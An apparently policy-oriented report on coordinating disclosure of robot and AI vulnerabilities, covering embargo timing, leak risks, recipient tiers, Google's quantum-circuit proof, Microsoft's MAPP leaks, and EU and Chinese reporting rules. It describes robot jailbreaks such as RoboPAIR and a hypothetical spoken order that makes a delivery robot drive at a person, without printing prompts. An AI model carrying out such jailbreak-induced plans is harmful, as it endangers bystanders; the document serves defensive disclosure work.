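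Other tests support the idea of two kinds of flaw. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) ran the same scans five times. Of the models' 158 findings that matched those of Snyk's conventional scanner, 134 appeared in all five runs. Only 14% of the models' additional findings did, and about half appeared just once, though many of these may have been false alarms. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) counted only confirmed flaws and found that one run caught, on average, 68–91% of what the same model found in two runs.

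None of these results is a rate per day. Converting them to one requires knowing how often attackers search a given product. If a hostile group scans it every 100 days and finds a given flaw half the time, r is 0.005, close to the middle rate. If a group scans an obscure robot every 1,000 days with the same success, r is 0.0005 and exposure during a 90-day embargo is about two days. Better AI makes each search more likely to succeed, but it doesn't by itself make anyone search a little-known machine. It may make searching so easy that people scan everything, in which case obscurity will stop helping.

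The public record doesn't yet show that secrecy has collapsed. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared more than 300,000 catalogued flaws from the past decade with data on fixes and attacks. Disclosures more than doubled in 2026, but the times from report to fix and from disclosure to attack had not noticeably changed. This is some evidence against assuming the highest rate for ordinary software. It can't rule out secret rediscovery, because attackers can go unnoticed for a long time. An older study that Lbath and colleagues cite found that attacks on undisclosed flaws lasted 312 days on average before disclosure.

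They also found that models with downloadable parameters reached comparable autonomy in finding and confirming flaws within months of the leading systems. Many people may therefore be able to find a flaw before a two-year embargo ends, even if only one company's best model can find it today. Because the table uses a constant rate, it overstates the benefit of such an embargo.

### After the patch comes out

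A finder can keep withholding the details of a flaw after the maker releases a fix, while owners install it. How much this helps depends on how quickly attackers can work out the flaw from the fix.

In the earlier illustration, 2% of the owners who have not yet updated do so each day. If attackers need 22 days to build an exploit, the average robot will then be open to attack for 32 days, compared with 49 days if they need only one day. Faster exploit writing would therefore add 17 days of exposure per robot, about as much as the whole 90-day embargo allows at the middle rate.

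Before AI could help, Ablon and Bogart's exploit developers needed a median of 22 days to write an exploit once they had found a usable flaw, and they finished 71% of their exploits within a month. An attacker who starts from a patch has to find the flaw too, but the patch shows where to look. AI companies now warn that exploits could follow fixes within hours, and the attack on marimo came after nine hours. Lbath and colleagues' data suggest that such cases haven't yet changed the general pattern.

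Updating at 2% a day is also optimistic for machines in workplaces. At that pace, 90% of robots would have the fix in under four months. Lbath and colleagues cite research that found patches for ordinary office software could take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's computers.

If attackers can read the patch, withholding a written description mainly stops people who can't work out the flaw from it themselves. Withholding protects more when the maker fixes the flaw on its own servers. Robot firmware falls somewhere in between, because makers often encrypt updates but attackers may be able to read them anyway, as the weakness in Unitree's update encryption shows.

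### Which secrets stay scarce

The rate of rediscovery also depends on what the finder withholds. A jailbreak prompt, the algorithm that found it, the list of commands a robot accepts and a firmware exploit all stay secret for different lengths of time.

An attacker who lacks a particular jailbreak prompt can use any other that works, so withholding it delays them only until they find a substitute, which can happen very quickly. *Policy Pulse* notes that the UK AI Security Institute had privileged access for its GPT-5.6 jailbreaks, which often took only hours, so outsiders might need longer. But even an average search of ten days would leave users exposed for 80 days of a 90-day embargo. Withholding the prompt still stops people who would only copy it, and it hinders defenders little if the model's maker has the prompt.

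The search algorithm is the least useful thing to withhold. RoboPAIR adapts PAIR, a published method for attacking chatbots. Robey and colleagues say that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had already used PAIR to test their own models. RoboPAIR mainly added information about the robot to the attacking model's instructions and a check that the robot could run the result. Other researchers could have thought of both changes. Publishing the algorithm has also let defenders use it to compare guardrails.

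The command list is more valuable to an attacker, because chatbot jailbreaks often fail on robots by producing commands that don't exist. But makers have to give the list to customers who write their own programs, and any of those customers can publish it. The list can stay hard to get if the maker sells the machine only to armed forces or under strict contracts. If anyone can order the robot, hiding the list would mostly obstruct people who need it to build independent safety checks.

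Firmware exploits are likely to stay scarce the longest. Laflamme needed about three months to work out his attack on the G1. Flaws in C, a language common in firmware, were also the hardest for the models in HoF-Bench to find. The median model found 31% of them, compared with 81% of the flaws in JavaScript.

But keeping the source code secret no longer gives much protection. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) gave seven models the compiled core of Windows, without its source. The best model found 116 distinct bugs, and a DeepSeek model had the lowest cost per bug, at $11. Windows is easier to study than a robot, because an AI agent can run any number of copies on ordinary computers. To attack a robot, someone has to buy one, extract its firmware and then turn a bug into control of the machine. Once one person shares the extracted firmware,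 nobody else has to do the first two steps.

A finder who can withhold only one thing should therefore usually withhold the firmware exploit. The firmware flaw is also the one the maker is most likely to be able to remove completely, so the embargo can end once that is done.

### Whether access matters more than knowledge

For attacks that use speech or printed signs, the need to get near the robot seems to limit harm more than the need to know the attack does, since an attacker that close could hurt a bystander without the robot.

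Suppose 100,000 people read a method and one in 10,000 would use it, so there are ten willing attackers. If the method requires being near the robot, and only one reader in 1,000 ever comes within range of that type, the expected number who can act is 0.01. If the method works through the maker's cloud service, all ten can act, and each may reach thousands of machines. The case for secrecy is much stronger for the cloud attack because knowledge is the only thing an attacker lacks.

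The example assumes that willingness and access are unrelated, which understates the risk. An angry employee already has access, and a bored passer-by might try a ready-made prompt that he would never have bothered to invent. Ready-made prompts matter most to people like these.

Limited access to a robot makes a working prompt harder to find as well as harder to use. Robey and colleagues point out that robots have limited computing power and, unlike chatbot services, generally can't answer many queries at once. Someone who has to try out prompts aloud on a police robot may also attract attention before finding one that works. A tested prompt is therefore worth more to that person than to someone attacking a chatbot. This difference disappears if the attacker can buy the same robot and practise at home, or download the model it uses. The self-driving model in the RoboPAIR tests could be downloaded,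 so an attacker could have searched for a working prompt in private for as long as necessary.

### Proving an attack without showing it

In March 2026 Google tried to convince the public that an attack existed while keeping the method secret. The attack was on elliptic curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and many other systems. A large enough quantum computer could break this cryptography, but nobody has built one. Google's researchers had found quantum circuits (sequences of operations for such a computer) that would break it in a few minutes with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the number in earlier estimates.

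*Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) explains why Google withheld the circuits. Publishing them might help attackers, but an unsupported claim could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies even if it was wrong. Google therefore published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check a claim without learning the secret behind it.

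Google wrote a public program that simulates a circuit on test inputs, checks the answers and counts the resources used. It then ran the program on its secret circuit in a system that produces a short mathematical certificate of the run. Anyone can check the certificate, which doesn't reveal the circuit. According to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), one circuit used at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million of the most resource-intensive operations, and gave the right answer on all 9,024 inputs. The circuit performs one step that the full attack repeats. The inputs came from the circuit's own hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, so Google could not simply choose easy ones. A circuit that failed on one input in 1,000 would have had about a 1 in 8,300 chance of passing.

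All of this depends on the public program being correct, and it wasn't. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how, in April, the security company exploited bugs in the program to produce a valid certificate for a circuit that appeared to use none of the resource-intensive operations. The circuit actually used nearly six million. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims still held. But the bugs showed that people who relied on the proof to avoid trusting Google's physicists still had to trust its programmers. Trail of Bits also argues that a proof can't replace eventual publication, because defenders often need the technical details.

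### What the news gives away

On 1 June, about two months after Google withheld its circuit design, Schrottenloher (2026) published one openly in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. It uses about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5–10% fewer of the resource-intensive operations. He also published the code.

*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest that then went further, with more than 100 participants and their AI agents improving one another's circuits on a public leaderboard. Circuits were scored by multiplying qubits by resource-intensive operations, so lower was better. By 26 July, less than four months after Google's announcement, the best circuit scored less than half as much as Google's. The comparison is loose because the contest set a slightly easier task, but a version closer to what a real attack would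 need still scored about a third lower than Google's.

Craig Gidney, who found Google's circuits, concluded that withholding them had been the wrong strategy. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), he writes that the announcement drew attention to a tiny field, and that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it. Anyone willing to use force could also learn from the announcement whom to threaten. "We should just publish openly," he writes. But Google had revealed more than the circuits' existence, because an earlier paper by the team contained the key technique. Gidney says Schrottenloher connected that paper to the announcement.

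Google's target for replacing the vulnerable cryptography is 2029, so two months of secrecy covered at most about 6% of the wait. In terms of the calculation above, F was very large and 1/r was small. The case is weak evidence about the harm, since the rediscoverers were friendly and the computer that could use the circuits doesn't exist. It is more worrying as evidence about how long a secret lasts after its owner announces it. Robots attract much more curiosity than quantum circuits, and more people have the skills to investigate them.

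For a robot, the most revealing part of an early warning may be the location of the flaw. The cheap models in HoF-Bench did well after receiving the right files, and a notice that names the faulty component gives an attacker with the code much the same help. Project Zero's early notices name only the maker and the product, which seems a sensible limit. But useful advice can also reveal the location. A maker can't tell owners to turn off Bluetooth without suggesting where the flaw is. This advice probably protects more people than it endangers if most owners can follow it, but it may do more harm than good if they need Bluetooth to operate the robot.

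Google's kind of proof would be hard to use for a robot jailbreak. The public program would have to run the robot's AI model, which is often confidential, and producing certificates for long calculations takes a lot of computing power. Trail of Bits suspects that Google left out some memory checks to reduce the amount of computation, which led to one of the bugs. Even a perfect proof would show only that the model produced a dangerous plan, not that the motors would carry it out or that a person would be in the way.

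A finder could instead demonstrate the attack to a coordinator, on a robot in an empty room, and let the coordinator confirm publicly that it works. The finder could also publish a hash of the full report. When the report came out, anyone could check it against the hash to confirm that the finder had written it by the date the hash was published. A maker that doubted the attack would still have to trust the coordinator's account of the demonstration.

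## Which companies, operators and researchers should get details before a fix

A finder who wants to keep an attack secret still has to tell the people who can stop it. Each additional recipient may protect more robots but may also leak the attack, by accident or on purpose.

### A test for each recipient

Before sharing details with anyone, a finder can ask what the recipient could do to reduce harm before the fix comes out, which of the five levels of detail it would need, and how likely it is to leak what it learns. A recipient that can't do anything useful with the details yet should get them later, however trustworthy it is.

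OpenAI's plan for serious flaws in widely used software uses similar criteria. Zorz reports that the criteria are what an organisation could do to protect others, how long that would take and how well the organisation keeps secrets. Each organisation gets only what its job requires, such as a list of warning signs to look for in network logs or a working proof of concept. The plan grew out of two months of private work on flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, PHP's maintainers led the fixes while companies such as Wiz and Cloudflare helped prepare other protections.

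The longer a recipient needs, the more likely a leak becomes. Suppose each recipient has a 0.1% chance per day of leaking the method to an attacker, independently of the others. With ten recipients, the chance of a leak is about 1% a day, and the formula used earlier for rediscovery gives the expected exposure.

| Recipients | Notice before the fix | Chance of a leak before the fix | Expected exposure from leaks |
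|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 days | 59% | 31 days |
| 10 | 7 days | 7% | 0.2 days |
| 1,000 | 7 days | 99.9% | 6 days |
| 1,000 | 1 day | 63% | 0.4 days |

The leak rate is invented, but at any constant rate, a company that needs a week to prepare should get the details about a week before the embargo ends, rather than when it starts. Telling 1,000 operators is close to telling the public, so a warning to them should contain only what the finder would be willing to publish.

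A leak also does less harm if attackers would soon have found the attack anyway. If they take ten days on average to find a working jailbreak, there is an 86% chance that they will have found one themselves by day 20. A finder can therefore share a jailbreak more widely than a firmware exploit, which stays scarce for longer.

### Microsoft's early warnings

Some of the best evidence on leaks comes from the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). Before releasing its monthly updates, Microsoft gives security companies in the program technical details of flaws, and occasionally proof-of-concept code, so they can write protections for their customers. Members can share threat data in return.

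Satter reports in *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* that Microsoft told members of its early warning system about flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July 2025. Microsoft first saw attempts to exploit them on 7 July, the day before it released its first patches. According to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws*, attackers breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state for at least some of the attacks, and Beijing denied involvement.

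Some experts thought a MAPP member had probably misused the information. Microsoft investigated but did not publish its findings, and a spokesman said there were "multiple working theories on the cause". FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) argues that Microsoft's later restrictions appear to confirm that Beijing passes MAPP information to hackers. But a company might impose such restrictions as a precaution, so they are weak evidence of a leak.

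The timing is better evidence of a leak, though attackers could also have found the flaws themselves. A researcher had broken into SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin in mid-May, so anyone following the contest knew it was possible. If an attacker working independently was equally likely to start on any day between the contest and 7 July, the chance of starting during the two weeks in which members had the details was about one in four. On that assumption, the timing multiplies the odds of a leak by about four, which is well short of proof.

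Microsoft had suspected leaks before. In 2012 it accused a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPtech, of breaking its non-disclosure agreement and exposing a serious Windows flaw. In 2021 it suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking flaws in its Exchange email servers before a global hacking campaign. Microsoft issues updates monthly, so three suspected leaks between 2012 and 2025 amount to about 2% of update rounds. The true figure could be lower if some suspicions were wrong, or higher if some leaks went undetected. There seems to be no public count of the attacks that early notices prevented, so it is hard to say whether the programme is worth the risk.

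Microsoft kept the programme but changed what some members receive. Members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government used to get proof-of-concept code before the fix (level 4). They now get a general written description when the patch comes out (level 2, and perhaps some of level 3), so their customers may be protected later. Restricting members by country is crude, since an honest company can lose early access while a careless one elsewhere keeps it, but a company can't reliably promise to keep details secret if its government can demand them.

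A finder can give a recipient less detail, less advance notice or both. Giving each recipient a slightly different copy of the report may also help, because a leaked copy could then be traced to its source. This might have shown how Laflamme's private link for Unitree ended up on X. It wouldn't identify a recipient who used the information without sharing the document.

### What each recipient needs

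The robot maker usually needs all five levels. The commands that the robot executed (level 5) show which of its physical limits failed, and often only the maker can change those limits. It therefore rarely makes sense to leave the maker out, even if it has leaked a report before. The finder can still send only the first two levels at first and hold the rest until someone provides a secure way to send it.

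The model's developer needs the prompt, the model's answer and the success rate, but not the robot's firmware flaws. Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) that they also need to know the model's version and whether the finder used it through a website, an API or another company's product. Most reporting forms identify the model only by name. This is a serious omission for a robot, because the robot maker's own instructions to the model may have made the attack possible.

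A rival developer should get the prompt if its model has the same weakness, since it needs the prompt to test a repair properly. The finder can often check this by trying the prompt on the rival's public model. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, so the finder shouldn't assume the first company will. A rival with the same weakness also has a reason to keep quiet, because publicity would hurt its product, while one whose model resists the attack has less reason to keep quiet and no urgent need for the prompt.

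Integrators combine robots, models and other software into a working system for a customer. They mostly need to know which combinations have the weakness and which settings to change. That is level 2 and some of level 3. An integrator that has written its own safety checks may want the prompt so it can test them. A coordinator could instead run the test without handing over the prompt.

For operators, the first two levels and clear instructions are usually enough. The finder or coordinator should consider directly warning a few operators, such as a hospital whose robots work around frail patients or a police force that uses robots near armed suspects, before the public notice because they may need a day or two to arrange a replacement. Most other operators can act on the public notice.

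Security vendors can help only if their software already protects the robots or filters what reaches the model. Those vendors need enough of level 3 to write a filter, and possibly a proof of concept to test it. Microsoft's experience is a reason to send the description first and the proof of concept late, if at all. If the robot can't run third-party security software, the vendor can do little before the fix and should not get details until then.

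Vetted researchers also cannot protect most users directly, but one or two of them can check a draft fix. OpenAI's plan includes using leading AI models to search for ways around a patch and for related flaws. Researchers who do this need level 4, but only once there is a draft fix to test. Others can apply for the details after publication, if a custodian like IBBIS exists for robot attacks by then.

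### Sending one report to everyone

Finders currently have to do most of this work themselves. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in the forms to report a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Several groups want to let finders submit one report and have someone else or a program pass it on.

Longpre and Appel proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center in March 2025. It would send reports to everyone along the supply chain, including data providers, model developers, hosting services and app developers, and eventually inform the public. For sensitive flaws, it would set the length of the embargo and handle requests to extend it. A robot maker would presumably count as an app developer. But Longpre and Appel acknowledge that it is hard to list every company that has built a given model into a product,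 and nobody seems to have such a list for robots.

#### FLARE-AI

Several of the same researchers released FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), an open-source website that implements part of the idea, on 1 July 2026. The finder first says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The site doesn't accept reports of such material and directs people to the proper authorities.

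For other flaws, the finder fills in a form with up to 30 fields, six of them required. The site turns the answers into a report that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the models named in it. The finder can choose among them or download the report and send it privately. The design gives developers the full technical details and incident databases only the public information, which roughly follows the principle of matching detail to need.

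Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. By default, FLARE-AI doesn't keep reports on its servers, which protects the finder from a leak there, but every recipient still has a copy.

FLARE-AI launched as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Reports can go into the existing platform of CERT/CC, a coordinator whose staff review them and, if necessary, contact other affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. A robot maker could hear about a flaw this way. None of the 32 organisations consulted on the design was a dedicated robot maker, though NVIDIA, which makes chips and AI models for robots, took part.

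Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, quotes no robot makers either, but reports a warning from Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence. She expects such schemes to struggle with a flood of reports, many of them minor. The Linux kernel team's experience suggests this is a real danger, and making it easier to send one report to a dozen companies could give them all the same problem.

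#### A clearinghouse and a private exchange

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would verify finders' identities, grade their jailbreaks against a common standard, and notify all affected AI developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. After the embargo, it would pay the finder from a fund supported by the developers and publish how long each repair took. It would also host shared collections of jailbreaks for training filters. These collections could be very useful, but they would also be among the most damaging things the clearinghouse could leak.

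Nobody has built this clearinghouse, and the proposal focuses on AI developers. The clearinghouse would also need to notify robot makers, because a developer's filter alone may not make a robot safe.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already has a working information exchange. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement from March 2025 that covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. By February 2026, members had shared collections of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete safety improvements, but hasn't given figures that would let outsiders check. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much companies use the exchange.

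The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the Forum's six members as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon runs many warehouse robots and Google DeepMind makes models for robots, but none of the six is mainly a robot maker. The Forum plans to try sharing information with outsiders, starting with other leading AI companies.

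The agreement also limits members to nine uses of the information, including improving safeguards, testing models and fixing their own systems. Warning customers isn't one of them, so it is unclear whether a developer that learned of a robot jailbreak through the Forum could tell the companies whose robots use its model. An explicit exception for such warnings would help, even if it covered only the first two levels.

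Two other schemes overlap with these. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which an NVIDIA-led alliance of more than 120 organisations proposed in August 2026. Companies would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses, and anyone affected would get prompt notice. The US government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse, launched in July, is for software flaws found with AI, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government had overstated what the clearinghouse could do, though it might help organisations decide what to patch first.

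| Scheme | Status in late 2026 | Would a robot maker hear about a flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure Coordination Center | Proposed | Probably, as an app developer |
| FLARE-AI | Demonstration, with a few recipients | Possibly, through CERT/CC |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse | Proposed | Not under the current proposal |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | In use among six companies | Not directly |
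| SAFE | Draft | Possibly, as an affected organisation |
| Gold Eagle | Launched | Unclear, and jailbreaks are not its purpose |

### A jailbreak that works on three models

Suppose a finder discovers a spoken order that makes a delivery robot drive at the person in front of it. The robot uses model A, which runs on its developer's servers. The same wording also gets a dangerous plan from model B, a rival's hosted model, and from model C, which anyone can download. The finder has seen a robot carry out such a plan only with model A.

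A reasonable timetable for a 60-day deadline, the period Transluce generally uses, might look like this. The dates are suggestions and don't come from any existing policy.

| When | Who | Levels | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The robot's maker and the developer of model A | 1–5 | Limit the robot's speed near people and block the prompt |
| Day 0 | The developers of models B and C | 1–4 | Test and repair their own models |
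| Day 0 | A coordinator | 1–4 | Confirm the attack and look for other affected robots |
| Day 3 | Other robot makers and integrators that use these models | 1–2 and part of 3 | Add checks, which the coordinator can test for them |
| Day 7 | Operators and the public | 1–2 | Turn off spoken orders or keep people out of the robot's way |
| Day 45 | Two vetted researchers | 1–4 | Look for ways around the draft fixes |
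| Day 53 | Security vendors whose filters protect these robots | 1–3 | Prepare and test filters |
| Day 60 | Everyone | 1–2 and the outline of 3 | Compare success rates before and after the fixes |
| Later | Vetted applicants | 4 | Study the attack and build better defences |

Operators get an early warning because they can act on it without knowing the attack prompt. An operator whose robot can't work without spoken orders has a harder choice, but at least knows to keep people at a distance. Hospitals and other high-risk operators could get the warning on day 5.

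Under this plan, five organisations have the prompt for 60 days and two researchers have it for 15. At an invented leak rate of 0.1% a day for each holder, the chance of a leak before publication is about 28%. Giving the prompt to 40 more robot makers and integrators on day 3 would raise that chance to 93%, so the coordinator tests their robots for them instead.

The finder should tell the developers of B and C without waiting for A to have a fix. Waiting would avoid about an 11% chance that one of the two leaks the prompt, but would delay their repairs by up to 60 days. Attackers would probably find a similar prompt well before the delay ended, so waiting would do more harm than a leak. The finder should also write to all three developers before signing a non-disclosure agreement with any of them, in case the agreement forbids telling the others.

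Model C is the hardest to handle. Its developer may not know who has downloaded it, so some robot makers will learn of the problem only from the public notice on day 7. If the developer is outside the Frontier Model Forum, as the developers of Qwen and DeepSeek are, it won't get the details through the Forum's exchange. For now, the finder would have to contact the three developers and the robot maker separately, and ask CERT/CC to look for everyone else.

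The timetable should change if details leak. OpenAI's plan calls for a review when that happens, and also when attackers exploit a flaw, a public patch reveals too much or repairs stall. If the prompt appeared on social media on day 20, the coordinator should send it to the other robot makers the same day. Withholding it would no longer keep it from attackers, and would leave engineers who had missed the post without it.

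## Whether governments should be told before a fix exists

The timetable for the delivery robot gives no role to governments, although they have powers that finders, makers and coordinators lack. A safety regulator can order a recall. A national cyber security agency can contact every hospital or police force that uses a particular robot, and these organisations are more likely to read its message than a stranger's. Nottinghamshire police ignored the finders of UniPwn, but someone there would probably have read a warning from the British government.

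Governments also break into other countries' computers, and unfixed flaws help them do it. An agency that collects reports of these flaws from many makers holds a list that both thieves and its own government's spies would want.

### What a government can do with an early report

*Why I'm in Favor of the EU Cyber Resilience Act* argues that customers who hear about a flaw in time may be able to protect themselves while they wait for a patch. This is especially true of robots, which owners can often switch off. Regulators could also help when a fix exists but few people install it. A regulator that had known about the Jeep flaw earlier might have pressed for a recall without waiting for the publicity.

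But early knowledge doesn't help if the government does little with it. Smith told DHS about the train brakes in 2012, and the government took 13 years to publish an advisory.

Technology companies have opposed early reporting for a different reason. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Balancing risk* argues that no government agency is in a position to help develop a patch, so early reports only expose the flaw to more people and take up the maker's staff time. This is a fair point about patches, but an agency can warn hospitals or order a recall without writing code.

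Attacks that a government knows about can be stolen from it. The US National Security Agency kept an attack on Windows called EternalBlue for its own use. A group called the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry attack used it to spread around the world, forcing British hospitals to cancel appointments. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many computers didn't have it yet.

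EternalBlue was a working exploit, though, and an agency that only issues warnings can usually manage with the first two levels of detail. If stolen, those details would help a thief carry out an attack that uses a printed sign to mislead a robot, but they would be much less help in exploiting a firmware flaw.

### The 2023 open letter

In 2023 the European Union was negotiating the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products. The draft required makers to tell government agencies about a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers were using it. On 3 October, 56 experts from organisations including Google, Panasonic and Citizen Lab objected in an open letter, according to EFF, a digital rights group that signed it.

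R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023) warned that dozens of agencies would gain a real-time database of unfixed flaws, which governments could use for spying and criminals could steal. The signatories thought a skilled person could reconstruct a flaw just from knowing it existed. They also expected makers to become less welcoming to researchers if each report set off a wave of notifications. Industry associations had made a similar case in June, when DIGITALEUROPE (2023) asked lawmakers to limit reporting to flaws that makers had already patched.

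The lawmakers' reply came mainly in the text they agreed a year later.

| What the letter asked for | What the final law does |
|---|---|
| A ban on using reported flaws for intelligence, surveillance or attacks | The articles on reporting require confidentiality but contain no such ban |
| Reports only after a fix or other effective mitigation is public | Makers must report within 24 hours, even without a fix |
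| No duty to report flaws that only good-faith researchers have exploited | Accepted |
| An international disclosure standard, ISO/IEC 29147, as the baseline | The articles on reporting don't mention it |

Lawmakers also let the first national team that receives a report delay passing it on. Ruohonen and Timmers (2024), in *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act*, explain that negotiators agreed to this because some companies and member states feared sensitive information would spread across Europe.

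The leak rate invented for the earlier examples, 0.1% a day for each recipient, can illustrate the letter's warning about leaks. If 27 national teams and one EU agency were told about a flaw, the chance of at least one leak within 90 days would be 92%. But the duty applies only after an attacker has exploited the flaw, so at least one attacker already knows about it. A leak could still bring in more attackers, which matters most when only one hostile group knows about the flaw. The ban on offensive use was probably the letter's strongest request, because it would have addressed one of the main risks without delaying any warnings.

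### What makers must report in the EU

The reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on sale. The law covers most hardware and software that connects to a network, so it should cover robot vacuums, robot dogs and humanoids. Ruohonen and Timmers list motor vehicles, medical devices and ships among the exemptions, so self-driving cars and surgical robots come under other rules.

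A maker must report an "actively exploited vulnerability". *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, defines this as a vulnerability that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has exploited in a system without its owner's permission. A maker must also report severe incidents, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into its software updates.

| Deadline for an exploited flaw | What the maker has to send |
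|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of the exploitation | An early warning, with the EU countries where the maker knows the product is available |
| 72 hours after learning of it | General information about the product, the flaw and the exploit, what users can do, and how sensitive the report is |
| 14 days after a fix or other mitigation becomes available | A final report on the flaw, its severity and the fix, with anything known about the attacker |

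The third deadline, for the final report, starts to run only when a fix or mitigation exists, so a maker that never produces either does not have to file one. The national team that received the first report can ask for updates in the meantime. For severe incidents, however, the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour report.

The maker submits every report through ENISA's online platform. The report goes at the same time to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), normally in the country where the maker takes its security decisions. A maker with no main base in the EU reports in the country of its EU representative or, if it has none, its main importer. That CSIRT then passes the report to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is sold, and gives the authorities that enforce product safety rules the information they need.

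The European Union also requires makers to tell affected users about an exploited flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. If a maker doesn't do this in good time, the CSIRT may do it instead. This could be the most useful part of the law for robots, because it gives someone other than the maker the authority to warn owners.

There is little evidence yet of how well the system works, and ENISA's first report on trends isn't due until September 2028. Ruohonen and Timmers think some makers may report too little, because it isn't clear whose evidence of an attack counts as reliable. Inspectors can carry out sweeps to check compliance, but they may struggle to prove what a company knew.

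### When a CSIRT may delay sharing a report

Ruohonen and Timmers thought in 2024 that the conditions for delay were loose enough to cover most cases. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) has since set stricter terms for holding a report back from other CSIRTs. The risks of sharing it must outweigh the benefits, and ordinary restrictions on handling it must not be enough. At least one of four further conditions must also hold:

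- The maker expects to provide a fix or other effective protection within 72 hours. If it misses that deadline, the CSIRT has to share the report.
- The report contains enough information for someone to build an exploit, particularly someone with limited skills. The delay ends when effective protection is available.
- The CSIRT can share part of the report, and that part is enough for the others to protect people.
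- The CSIRT is already acting as a coordinator for the flaw. The delay then lasts only as long as strictly necessary and until the parties agree to disclosure.

A CSIRT may also withhold a report from a particular counterpart that has suffered a security breach or can't keep the report confidential. If someone has compromised the platform, the CSIRT can stop using it. ENISA normally still sees the report, though in rare cases it gets only a general description at first.

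The second condition could apply to many attacks on robots, such as a spoken order that makes a robot hit people. But guidance to users can count as protection, so the delay may end as soon as the maker tells owners how to turn off voice control. If no such advice would work, the delay could last for months while operators in other countries remain unaware of the attack. In that case, the CSIRT would do better to share the first two levels of detail and withhold the wording of the order, as the third condition allows.

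### Why a laboratory attack may fall outside the duty

Under EU rules, makers would probably not have had to report most of the robot attacks in earlier sections. RoboPAIR, UniPwn and Laflamme's work on the G1 all came from researchers, and the European Union says makers shouldn't have to report flaws that people find in good faith. Unitree would have had to report UniPwn only after learning that someone had used it maliciously.

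The definition also leaves a gap for jailbreaks, because it covers exploitation without the permission of the system's owner. A man who jailbreaks his own robot and uses it to attack a neighbour is the owner, so he has given permission. The attack might still qualify as a severe incident, but the legal criteria for severity are the effect on data and functions and the spread of malicious code, and they don't include injury.

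Anyone may report a flaw voluntarily, whether or not attackers have used it. ENISA's platform didn't yet accept voluntary reports in October 2026, so the agency told outside finders to contact a national CSIRT directly. Someone who finds an attack on a robot that works only in a laboratory can therefore get an official warning sent to operators, but the robot's maker has no duty to ask for one.

### China's rule for makers

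China requires companies to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it, even if no one has exploited it and no fix exists. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) describes the rules, the *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, which three Chinese authorities issued in July 2021 and which took effect that September.

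The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* adds that researchers may not publish details before the maker has had a reasonable chance to release a fix. The rules also forbid giving unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's maker. A researcher in China who found the delivery-robot jailbreak could warn a foreign robot maker about its own machine, but couldn't lawfully warn a hospital abroad or ask CERT/CC to look for other affected products.

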